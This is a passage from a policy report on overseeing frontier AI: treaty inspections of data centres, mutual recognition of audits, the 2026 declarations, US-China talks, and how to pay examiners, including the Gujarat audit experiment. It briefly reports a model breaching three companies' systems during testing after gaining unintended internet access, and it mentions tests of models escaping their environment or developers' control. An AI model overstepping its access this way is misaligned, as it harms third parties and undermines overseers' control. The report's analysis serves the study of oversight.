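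A larger problem is that the sanction would be weakest against the countries that matter most. Many governments could manage without Eastland's software, but few without American software, and the United States and China could both refuse certification. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the major powers share an interest in safe aviation and in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but that their interests in AI diverge. The plan therefore seems best suited to spreading rules that the United States or China has already accepted, or to a smaller club of like-minded countries, which the paper also considers.

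### Inspecting data centres and laboratories

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites to check that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. The inspectors count the material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. A similar agency for AI would send inspectors to data centres and laboratories to check, for instance, that nobody was training a model above an agreed size.

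The strictest proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would bar parties from developing such a system and require them to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop countries outside the treaty from doing so. Only parties could own chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. The draft goes further than the nuclear treaty because the institute believes that even one accidental violation anywhere would be too many. Inspectors would find this standard very hard to meet because they can miss violations.

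What inspectors could find depends on what they check:

| What they check | How | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Count them, read unique serial numbers and compare these with sales records | Chips bought secretly, or powerful gaming chips outside the rules |
| Electricity | Satellite images, grid connections and power meters | Small sites, and what the computers are calculating |
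| Training records | Compare logs and code with what the computers did | Work on computers that nobody declared |
| Staff | Interview engineers and managers | Whatever staff don't know or are afraid to say |

Arms control offers a precedent for counting chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points to nuclear treaties that allow a limited number of tightly structured visits, in which inspectors count the warheads on a missile. Inspectors could similarly visit chip factories to check that the products meet agreed rules. However, such visits are easily disrupted. American and Russian inspections under the New START treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

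Chips and electricity are useful signs of a large training run because it needs a lot of both. If each chip in the earlier example of a 10^26-operation run on 10,000 chips uses 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the run would need 20 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But a developer could spread the chips over twenty sites, with 500 chips and 1 megawatt at each. Each site would look much more like an ordinary commercial building and would fall below the 1,000-chip licence threshold that Trager and colleagues suggest.

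Splitting a training run across small data centres has usually made it less efficient. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, nevertheless assume that developers will learn to do it with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres too. Governments could look for undeclared sites with satellites and spies, but a country would find it much harder to prove that it has no such sites than to show what it has built.

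Inspectors also need to know what the declared computers are doing. Harack and colleagues describe a way to check this without revealing a company's secrets to a rival country. While Cedar trains a model, its computers produce a short digital fingerprint of the code and data they are using. The fingerprint reveals nothing by itself, but if Cedar later substitutes different files, the fingerprints won't match. Cedar then sends the real files to a neutral data centre that the countries have built and guard together. Software there confirms the match, tests whether the run obeyed the treaty, and releases only the verdict.

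The chips themselves could produce the fingerprints, since some leading ones already have suitable security features. But inspectors might not trust a rival's chips, because nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The alternative is to attach simpler devices to the network cables that connect the chips. Both sides could build and examine these devices together, perhaps within months, though nobody yet knows what it would cost to install them in every large data centre. Either way, inspectors would have to monitor the hardware continuously so that Cedar could not connect a computer that produced no fingerprints.

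Interviews with staff would be quicker to arrange. An engineer could explain why a training run stopped or mention a project missing from the records. But Harack and colleagues don't think an agreement should rely mainly on interviews, because staff may be unreliable and may reveal secrets. The dismissals at OpenAI showed how uneasy employees can become about talking to outsiders, even when no foreign government is involved.

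In mid-2025, Harack and colleagues judged that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is also fairly optimistic, but finds that the vast majority of methods need years of research first. Inspectors under a treaty signed in 2027 could therefore start by counting chips and visiting declared sites. This would show where large training runs were possible, but not whether each run obeyed the rules.

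Even perfect instruments would not settle how to respond to a violation. The IAEA can refer a country to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. Trager and colleagues also point out that the nuclear treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would instead have to concentrate on the most powerful countries, because the leading developers are there.

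### Accepting each other's audits

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts an examination carried out in another. If the EU and Illinois recognised each other's auditors, Cedar could give both the same report on its security instead of paying for two. Trager and colleagues describe an existing system for electrical equipment, run by the International Electrotechnical Commission, in which testing bodies review each other's work and countries may not repeat a test that another member has done.

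Mutual recognition of auditors works only if every country applies the same standard with similar care. If one of ten participating countries approved every auditor who applied, any developer could hire an auditor there, and the other nine countries would have to accept the reports. Peer review reduces this danger, but for AI it should include repeating some of the tests.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for organisations that develop or use AI, and it might be suitable for certifying frontier developers. To meet it, an organisation must have an AI policy, give named people responsibility for it, assess risks and effects on people, check its own work and correct what goes wrong. An outside certifier can confirm that it does these things. Agreements between national accreditation bodies help certificates under such standards gain acceptance abroad, so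 part of the system needed for mutual recognition already exists.

But the standard covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe. It sets no limit on how much help a model may give with a biological weapon, no minimum level of security for model weights, and no conditions under which a company must delay a release. The certifier doesn't have to test a model for dangerous skills, and the organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate covers. Certification, like a yearly audit against a developer's own safety framework, can confirm that procedures exist without showing that they are strict enough.

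Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that the company disclosed in July 2026 that its model Claude had breached three companies' systems during testing, after a configuration error gave the model internet access. The certificate was never a guarantee against such breaches, so a government that accepted it as proof of control over frontier models would be misreading it.

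Government testing institutes could help write the missing standards. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched a network of these institutes in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, which can show whether two institutes get the same result on the same model. The network can't compel a developer to cooperate, and China did not join at the launch.

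### What governments signed in 2026

On September 21, 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It asks companies for transparent safety protocols, mandatory testing before deployment, and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that would set standards, enable verification, and bring countries together when AI passes certain levels of capability.

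Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported 22 signatories, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) breaks the total down into 21 countries and the European Commission. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported that support later grew to nearly 30 countries, according to the Finnish foreign ministry. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories.

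The statement uses the word "mandatory" but doesn't require anyone to test anything. It doesn't define the levels of capability or create the institution. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that the statement does not call outright for a slowdown. The statement's main value is that a large group of countries now agrees on what to negotiate.

Britain and France signed the Paris Declaration on November 9. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the other government signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

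The Paris text comes closer than the September statement to meeting the practical needs of mutual recognition. The signatories agree to build a common framework for evaluation, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and share testing tools in a public repository. If two institutes reported results in the same format, a third country could see where they disagreed. The declaration also calls for compliance with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", wording that would let a country adopt another's standard instead of writing its own.

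The declaration's promises about outside examination are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". OpenAI could reasonably argue that its November contracts with four evaluators already satisfy this. The commitment to have ways of shutting models down is firmer, because it expressly includes models in training and internal use. But the declaration contains no penalty for breaking either promise.

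Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework for evaluating commercial AI would be very hard to create before the United States has a domestic one. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, was more hopeful and suggested that mid-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's to persuade the largest companies to follow the September guidelines. Both could be right, because companies might accept a common audit to keep customers in those places, but only the US federal government could order an American developer to admit foreign inspectors.

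### Paying for an international inspectorate

The IAEA shows how states could finance inspections together. Its regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, of which roughly €150 million pays for nuclear verification. Each member's share is based on the UN's scale of contributions, which depends mainly on national income and has a minimum of 0.001% and a maximum of 22%. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, which is above the UN maximum, because the agency has fewer members than the UN and adjusts the shares.

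An AI inspectorate with the same €150 million a year might employ 150 specialists at €300,000 each, including travel and overheads, for €45 million, and spend the rest on computing, equipment and security. Its staff would be about four times as large as that of the EU's evaluation unit in July 2026. The neutral data centre is assumed to cost €1 billion over five years. The table uses rounded shares of 25% for the United States and 20% for China, and every AI figure in it is invented.

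| | Inspections only | Inspections and neutral data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Total yearly budget | €150 million | €350 million |
| United States | €37.5 million | €87.5 million |
| China | €30 million | €70 million |
| Country paying the minimum share | €1,500 | €3,500 |

Even the larger budget is small compared with the $10 billion or more that a very large developer spends on AI over three years, so money alone should not prevent the creation of an inspectorate. Frontier developers are also concentrated in a few countries, whereas the IAEA applies its safeguards in more than 180. But AI specialists are expensive, and the budget excludes the cost of fitting network devices in every large data centre.

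Compulsory contributions would free the inspectorate from depending on developers' fees, but a large contributor can pay late or threaten to leave. If the United States withheld its share in the example, the inspectorate would lose a quarter of its income, perhaps just after an unwelcome report on an American company. A reserve worth a year's spending would partly protect it.

The budget would also have to grow with the number of data centres. IAEA members have often resisted real increases in the regular budget, so the agency relies on voluntary contributions for some of its work. Donors can choose what these contributions support, which would be a problem if the donors were also under inspection. A treaty could avoid this by tying contributions partly to how many advanced chips each country has. Countries with more chips would then pay more, in line with the inspection work they create,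 but they would also have another reason to hide chips.

### Secrecy and military use

An inspector who can establish that a training run obeyed the rules may also learn how to copy it. Trager and colleagues give this as a main reason for certifying countries rather than companies, because national regulators would deal with the companies and pass much less information abroad. This doesn't solve the problem entirely, because an international body might need to know about a new, more efficient training method to set a sensible compute threshold, and the country where it was invented would want to keep it secret.

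The IAEA faced a similar difficulty after the 1991 Gulf War, when it began to use intelligence from member states about hidden nuclear sites. It let only a few staff see the intelligence, made them sign confidentiality agreements and punished leaks. Countries could also brief its director privately. These precautions would help an AI inspectorate too, though a stolen training method could be worth billions to a rival company. The neutral data centre would be safer because no inspector would need to read the files, provided both sides trusted its security.

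Trager and colleagues exclude systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, since they expect arms control to take longer than civilian rules. National laws often exempt such systems too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds exemptions for defence and national security across its sample, most clearly in the EU's AI Act. It adds that governments often regulate these uses through unpublished documents, so outsiders can't tell whether any rules exist.

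The exemption is easy to exploit because one general-purpose model can serve both hospitals and armies. If Cedar's government took over its next training run and called it a defence project, civilian inspectors would lose access to the model while the danger stayed the same. A treaty could narrow the gap by covering every large training run, whoever ordered it, and exempting only later military use of the model. Harack and colleagues think their methods could eventually verify rules for data centres even where governments do sensitive work. They are much less hopeful about weapons, where they expect only limited verification after five years of effort.

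Governments could make later inspections easier by keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, as Harack and colleagues recommend. A country is more likely to admit foreign inspectors to a building that contains only the computers they are there to inspect.

### The US-China dialogue

No international inspectorate could cover frontier AI development without the United States and China, and talks between the two have gone slowly. When officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to US limits on chip exports, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that China naturally sees an American proposal to restrict a technology as a trap. Even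 so, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the US and Chinese governments in the spring of 2026 and revived the idea of an emergency channel. In late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and on a channel for reporting incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no opening date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

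An AI incident channel between the US and China depends on each government knowing what happens inside its own companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to require its major developers to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other. An AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would probably trigger a notification. Congress has not passed a national reporting requirement for frontier developers.

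On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the US-China dialogue on AI. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that China's foreign ministry has called the dialogue an "important pathway" and wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI. None of this amounts to an agreement to admit inspectors, and Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

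Exchanging test methods is still a sensible place to start. The two countries could agree on how to measure whether a model helps with a biological weapon or escapes its test environment, and leave aside the political content that China's filing system also checks. Each could keep its test questions secret. Both could then test the same openly available model and compare results without access to each other's laboratories. If the results differed widely, they would have to find out why before either could rely on the other's inspections.

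## Who pays the examiner

National governments would pay for an international inspectorate, but American laws and bills mostly let a developer choose and pay its own examiner. This auditee-pays arrangement costs taxpayers very little, but an examiner who writes a harsh report may lose the client. The alternatives change where the money comes from, who chooses the examiner, or both.

| Payment model | Who pays first | Who chooses the examiner | What the examiner has reason to do |
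|---|---|---|---|
| Company hires and pays | The developer | The developer | Keep the client |
| Pool | Developers, through a common fund | A regulator | Satisfy the regulator |
| Levy | Every covered developer | A public body | Protect the levy from industry lobbying |
| Government budget | Taxpayers | A public body | Follow the priorities of whoever sets the budget |
| Insurance | The developer, through premiums | The insurer | Help the insurer avoid large claims |
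| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors choose whom to fund, but the developer decides whom to admit | Please donors and keep access |

The developer may later recover its costs by charging customers more, so whoever pays first does not always bear the cost in the end.

### When the developer chooses

California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on the state's two new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful about what they say so that developers will invite them back. She asked what they were leaving out to keep their access and contracts.

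A developer can shop for a lenient report even if every auditor is honest. Suppose Cedar's safety work is borderline, so that an auditor chosen at random has a 40% chance of finding a material deviation. If Cedar first sounds out three auditors who judge independently and hires the most favourable, the chance of a bad report falls to 6.4%, because all three would have to find a deviation. Auditors who notice which of them gets hired will also learn that being lenient brings them more work.

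The Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act ban making an examiner's pay depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire a different examiner next year.

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives bans result-based pay for the yearly compliance auditor, but its section on licensed verifiers has no provisions on pay, although verifiers have to make the more difficult judgement. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and make them report their revenue and sources of funding. Those rules could also set a minimum contract length or require a developer to explain why it dropped a verifier.

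Credit ratings are a well-known example of the problem. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that support her. Griffin and Tang compared how two teams at a single rating agency judged collateralised debt obligations (bundles of loans that banks sell to investors). The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that charges the companies it rates with one that charges investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the first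 agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Governments have mostly let companies keep choosing their own examiners and tried smaller fixes instead. In 2008, New York's attorney general got rating agencies to charge upfront for their work. After the Enron scandal, three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly. Congress did not adopt the idea, but it restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they tested one.

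### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons to measure its air and water pollution. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Yet factories often paid less for a report than it would have cost to take the samples, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them.

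The researchers changed the rules for two years together with the state's pollution control board. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. They chose 233 at random for the new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
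- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

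Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules, where auditors had no warning that anyone might check. For airborne particles from boilers, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors had reported 73% of the factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that contained only 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors had evidently invented many of their figures and chosen ones that would pass without attracting attention.

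Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at the factories the researchers had assigned them to, so the improvement can't be due only to better auditors joining the scheme.

The factories changed their behaviour too. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. The fall came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The board's penalties probably explain this pattern, because an honest report put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of punishment. The board threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over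 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases below one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits at about $7,300, but they warn that these numbers rest on strong assumptions.

### What Gujarat can teach about AI

The experiment tested the four changes together, so each one's contribution is unknown. Reported pollution rose sharply at the assigned factories when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers doubt that the other parts would work well separately. An auditor could keep a higher fee without doing better work if no one checked, and a reputation for leniency would still win clients if auditors were checked but not assigned.

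The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. Two engineers who measure the same chimney a week apart with the same instruments can expect similar results, but two careful examiners could disagree about whether Cedar's model gives useful help with a biological weapon. A bonus for matching the second examiner might then lead the first to guess the second's answer. Other parts of an AI audit are more like a pollution reading. A second examiner could confirm whether Cedar ran all 500 attempts it promised, or whether managers released the model before the results arrived.

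Random assignment also depends on having enough examiners. Gujarat had 42 audit firms and hundreds of factories in the first year of the experiment. If only three firms can examine a frontier developer, and two of them already work for Cedar, a random draw doesn't achieve much. Each new AI examiner needs time to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases, and three years might suit AI.

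The factories were small or medium-sized businesses that had invested less than about $2 million each. A frontier developer has far more money to fight an assignment in court or hire the auditor's best staff. The pollution board also punished bad results, whereas under the July text of the FRONTIER Act Cedar could ignore its verifier's advice. Better reports might then change Cedar's behaviour less than they changed the factories'. And because the experiment lasted only two years, it couldn't show whether the auditors and the people checking them would eventually collude.

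Even so, this study provides the best available evidence on how to pay examiners, because it compared randomly chosen groups and measured both the reports and the pollution. It counts heavily against relying on certificates and the threat of losing them, since Gujarat had both and the reports were still false.

A similar pool for AI would not be hard to design. Cedar would pay a fixed fee into a fund, a regulator would assign it a licensed verifier for three years, and a second verifier would repeat part of the work. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order repeat assessments, so the main additions would be the fund and the power to assign verifiers. The researchers provided the money in Gujarat, so the experiment doesn't show how companies would react to paying for an examiner they had not chosen. The regulator would also gain influence over verifiers, and a politically motivated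 official could send the harshest one to a company out of favour. Random assignment among qualified verifiers would guard against this.

### Paying for vigilance

A regulator that pays examiners also has to decide what to reward. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to argue that paying them for each unsafe developer they catch would backfire.

In their model, private regulators choose whether to spend money on good detection methods. AI companies see how good their regulator is and then decide whether to take safety precautions. A company that skips them develops its product faster and is more likely to beat its rivals, but it risks a disaster. The government can pay the regulators in two ways. A *bounty* rewards a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. A *vigilant incentive* pays every regulator except those the government finds to have missed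 an unsafe company.

Suppose a careful regulator spends 1 unit more than a lax one, and either kind of payment is worth 1.2 units. The lax regulator never catches anyone, and companies behave safely only under the careful one.

| Payment | Careful regulator's net gain | Lax regulator's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive | 0.2 | 0 |

A careful regulator deters its companies from taking risks, so it earns no bounty for catching unsafe ones. It would do better to save the money it spends on being careful, but once it becomes lax, the companies take risks again. Under the vigilant incentive, a careful regulator keeps its 1.2 units because its companies are safe, while a lax one loses the payment because it missed the unsafe ones.

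To make care worthwhile for the regulator, the payment must exceed *c* / (1 − *p*²), where *c* is the extra cost of being careful and *p* is the chance that a lax regulator catches an unsafe company. In the example, any payment above 1 unit is enough when *p* is zero. If a lax regulator catches half of the unsafe companies, the government has to offer more than 1.33 units, because the regulator keeps its payment more often by luck.

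Bova and colleagues also simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that gradually copied their more successful peers. With bounties, regulators stopped investing, and companies behaved much as they would have without any regulators. With vigilant incentives, many but not all regulators became careful. If companies became safe whatever their regulator did, a lax regulator kept the whole payment without spending anything, so some regulators grew complacent until unsafe companies returned. When payments were very generous, regulators kept slowing companies down even where the risks were small and the public would have gained from faster progress.

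The government in this model has to find out which regulators missed something, so it would need its own monitoring, as the researchers acknowledge. A lax regulator of catastrophic risk could still go unnoticed for years. Repeating some of the examiners' tests, as in Gujarat, would expose some failures sooner. The Gujarat bonus also avoided the problem with bounties because it rewarded accuracy, so an auditor could earn the full amount at a clean factory.

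Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier can lose its licence for missing a failure, which resembles the penalty half of a vigilant incentive. But the bill provides no payment for careful work. A careful verifier would have to recover its higher costs from developers, and Bova and colleagues expect AI companies to pay more to a regulator they think will judge them favourably.

### Levies and public budgets

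Developers could also pay a levy that funds a public examiner, whether or not the examiner visits them in a given year. Listed companies in the United States similarly pay fees to support the board that inspects their auditors.

The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois Act charge developers fees for a much smaller purpose. The federal bill would require large developers to file a yearly statement naming their main owners, and to pay enough to cover the cost of that registry. A developer that operated a frontier model without a current statement would owe $10,000 a day. Illinois also requires a disclosure statement and a fee. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the bill did not specify the fee amount and that disclosure failures carry a penalty of up to $1,000 a day. Penalties under the Illinois law go into a state fund for settlements from consumer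 protection and corporate lawsuits, so they would not pay for examinations either.

Congress could turn the federal fee into a proper levy by letting it pay for repeat assessments and the licensing of verifiers. A public examiner with this income would not have to win clients. It would still have some reason to worry about the largest developers, because there are so few frontier developers. If Cedar paid 40% of the levy and moved its business abroad, the examiner would lose 40% of its income. Large developers might also lobby Congress to lower the rate after an embarrassing report. A reserve fund and a rate fixed for several years would reduce both dangers.

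Funding the examiner from general taxation removes its financial link with the industry, and the agency can send its own staff or hire whomever it prefers. But the public then pays to check a risk that companies create for profit, and legislators can cut the budget in any year. The small evaluation unit in Brussels and CAISI's modest funds suggest that governments have so far been reluctant to spend much. A levy seems better for routine work, with a guaranteed minimum from the public budget so that the examiner can continue if a large developer leaves or refuses to pay.

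### Compulsory insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, argues against the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act and similar schemes. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. Insurers would then choose the examiner, and they would lose their own money if the assessment was wrong.

Suppose the law required Cedar to buy $10 billion of cover for harm from its models. Before setting a premium, the insurer would examine Cedar, or hire specialists to do it, to estimate how likely it was to pay out. If the examination were too lenient, the insurer would charge too little and could face an enormous claim. Cedar could lower its premium by improving its safeguards. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have far less at stake than the insurer, because it would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe.

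An insurer would struggle to set a price because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate one. Suppose five developers have each operated for four years without a catastrophe. That record would occur about one time in twenty if each developer's true risk were 14% a year, and almost every time if it were one in a million. The record therefore fits both figures reasonably well, yet the expected yearly claims on Cedar's policy would be $1.4 billion at the higher risk and $10,000 at the lower. An insurer would have to rely on tests and expert judgement, the same uncertain evidence that a verifier uses.

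CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the system airline staff use to report safety problems. The database would help insurers price common losses, such as fraud or an agent deleting a customer's files, because claims would accumulate quickly. It would help less with a disaster that has never happened, though a record of near misses like the Hugging Face break-in would be useful.

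A catastrophe could also bankrupt the insurer. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop like the one for nuclear power, where reactor operators buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds as another source of money. Investors would put cash into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but would lose some or all of the cash if a defined disaster occurred. Regulators could require a developer to maintain a minimum amount of these bonds. Investors would then want to know how dangerous Cedar was, though they would lack the same data as insurers.

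Trout (2024) proposes a government programme instead. Developers whose models exceeded a threshold of effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms, would have to pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on effective compute and the government's estimate of the risk. The programme could start without decades of claims. But if the fee depended mainly on compute, a careless developer would pay about as much as a careful one with an equally large model, and neither would have much reason to improve.

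Insurers might not be strict examiners in any case. They compete for clients too, and one could win business by asking few questions and limiting what its policy covers. In a LawAI post, an employee of an AI insurance start-up asks whether insurers will spread good safety practices or merely help policyholders escape liability through legal manoeuvres. An insurer also cares only about harm its client would have to pay for. If victims of misuse rarely won in court, a cheap policy and a superficial inspection could make good business sense.

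For these reasons, compulsory insurance seems a useful addition for ordinary losses but a poor replacement for independent examiners of catastrophic risk. A public regulator could still ask insurers to share what they learn, since a sudden rise in a developer's premium would be a warning.

### Donors and the size of the evaluation sector

Several of the best-known evaluators are non-profits that depend partly on donations. This protects their income when they criticise a developer, but the developer can still cut off their access. Donors may also lose interest or prefer to fund work on some risks over others, and nobody has to fund the dull work of checking the same company every year.

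METR has become much richer in 2026. CNBC (2026) reports that METR's tax filing shows $13.6 million in contributions for 2024, and that in August 2026 METR announced it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its $71 million is less than 1% of the $10 billion that a developer must spend on AI over three years to enter the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

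That is too few people to examine the whole industry. If a thorough yearly audit took ten specialists six months (an invented figure), auditing ten developers would take 50 person-years, more than METR's entire staff could provide if they did nothing else. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania told CNBC that the sector is "not robust enough right now". Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they test.

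Commercial firms are adding testing capacity. Vals AI, a start-up that builds tests of how well models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Testing whether a model is good at legal or financial work is different from testing whether it could escape its developer's control, so not all of this growth will help with catastrophic risk. Large accounting and consulting firms have many more staff, but they also sell other services to technology companies and may not want to offend those clients.

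Anthropic has hired Faculty, a specialist AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to place staff inside Anthropic to test its safeguards. Anthropic pays Faculty directly, saying the work is urgent, but CNBC reports that Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic has also discussed trials with METR and other non-profits, in which the non-profits would use their own funds.

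In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators proposed a partial remedy that does not depend on new funding rules. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they want developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff, and full control over what the groups publish. A developer that dropped one critical group would still have to deal with the others.

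## What compliance costs

A developer that undergoes an outside examination pays the examiner's fee, but it also needs staff to prepare records and answer questions, and a secure place for the examiner to work. It may have to fix problems the examiner finds, and if the examination delays a release, the delay can be the largest cost.

| Part of the bill | What it covers | How it changes with the developer's size |
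|---|---|---|
| Examiner's fee | Specialists' time and computing power for tests | Partly fixed, but rises with the number of models and sites |
| Developer's own staff | Records, internal checks, interviews and legal advice | Partly fixed, but rises with the number of teams |
| Secure access | Reading rooms, monitored laptops and confidentiality agreements | Mostly fixed |
| Repairs | Better filters, monitoring or security | Design work is mostly fixed, but running costs rise with customer use |
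| Delay | Sales that start later | Rises with the new model's expected sales |

### Preparation, access and repairs

The law firm Cooley advises developers to start preparing for the Illinois audit well before 2028, because new governance arrangements can take a long time to design. It also recommends keeping consistent records of tests, risk assessments and incidents. Cooley sells this kind of advice, but an auditor would certainly ask for those records. Legal fees add to the cost of compliance, because an audit report that exposes a gap between a company's policies and its practice could become evidence in an investigation or a lawsuit.

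Security rules, such as requiring auditors to read documents on the company's premises, can slow an audit. If they added 10% to the auditor's hours, a $5 million audit might cost $500,000 more. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. That might save time, but the auditor would need a way to check that the summary left out nothing important.

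Fixing the problems an examination finds can cost much more than the examination itself, and the running cost of a fix depends on how many people use the model. If a better filter adds 1% to the cost of the computing used to answer customers, a developer that spends $5 billion a year on this computing would pay $50 million a year for the filter, while one that spends $100 million would pay $1 million.

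Some of the money a developer spends to pass an audit pays for work it had already promised to do. If it promised 500 tests and ran only 300, it owes the other 200 with or without an auditor. An estimate of what an audit law costs should therefore count only the work that the law adds.

### Estimates for AI

No published price for a full audit of a frontier developer had been found by December 2026. Figures exist for some components, such as the roughly $400,000 of free model use in METR's investigation at OpenAI, but that figure excludes salaries and covers a single incident. The model use would also have cost OpenAI less than the list price, because it runs the models itself.

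The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk AI system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used figures from the Commission's supporting study to estimate that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on that study replied that the think tank had treated a worst case as typical, because many companies already did some of what the Act required.

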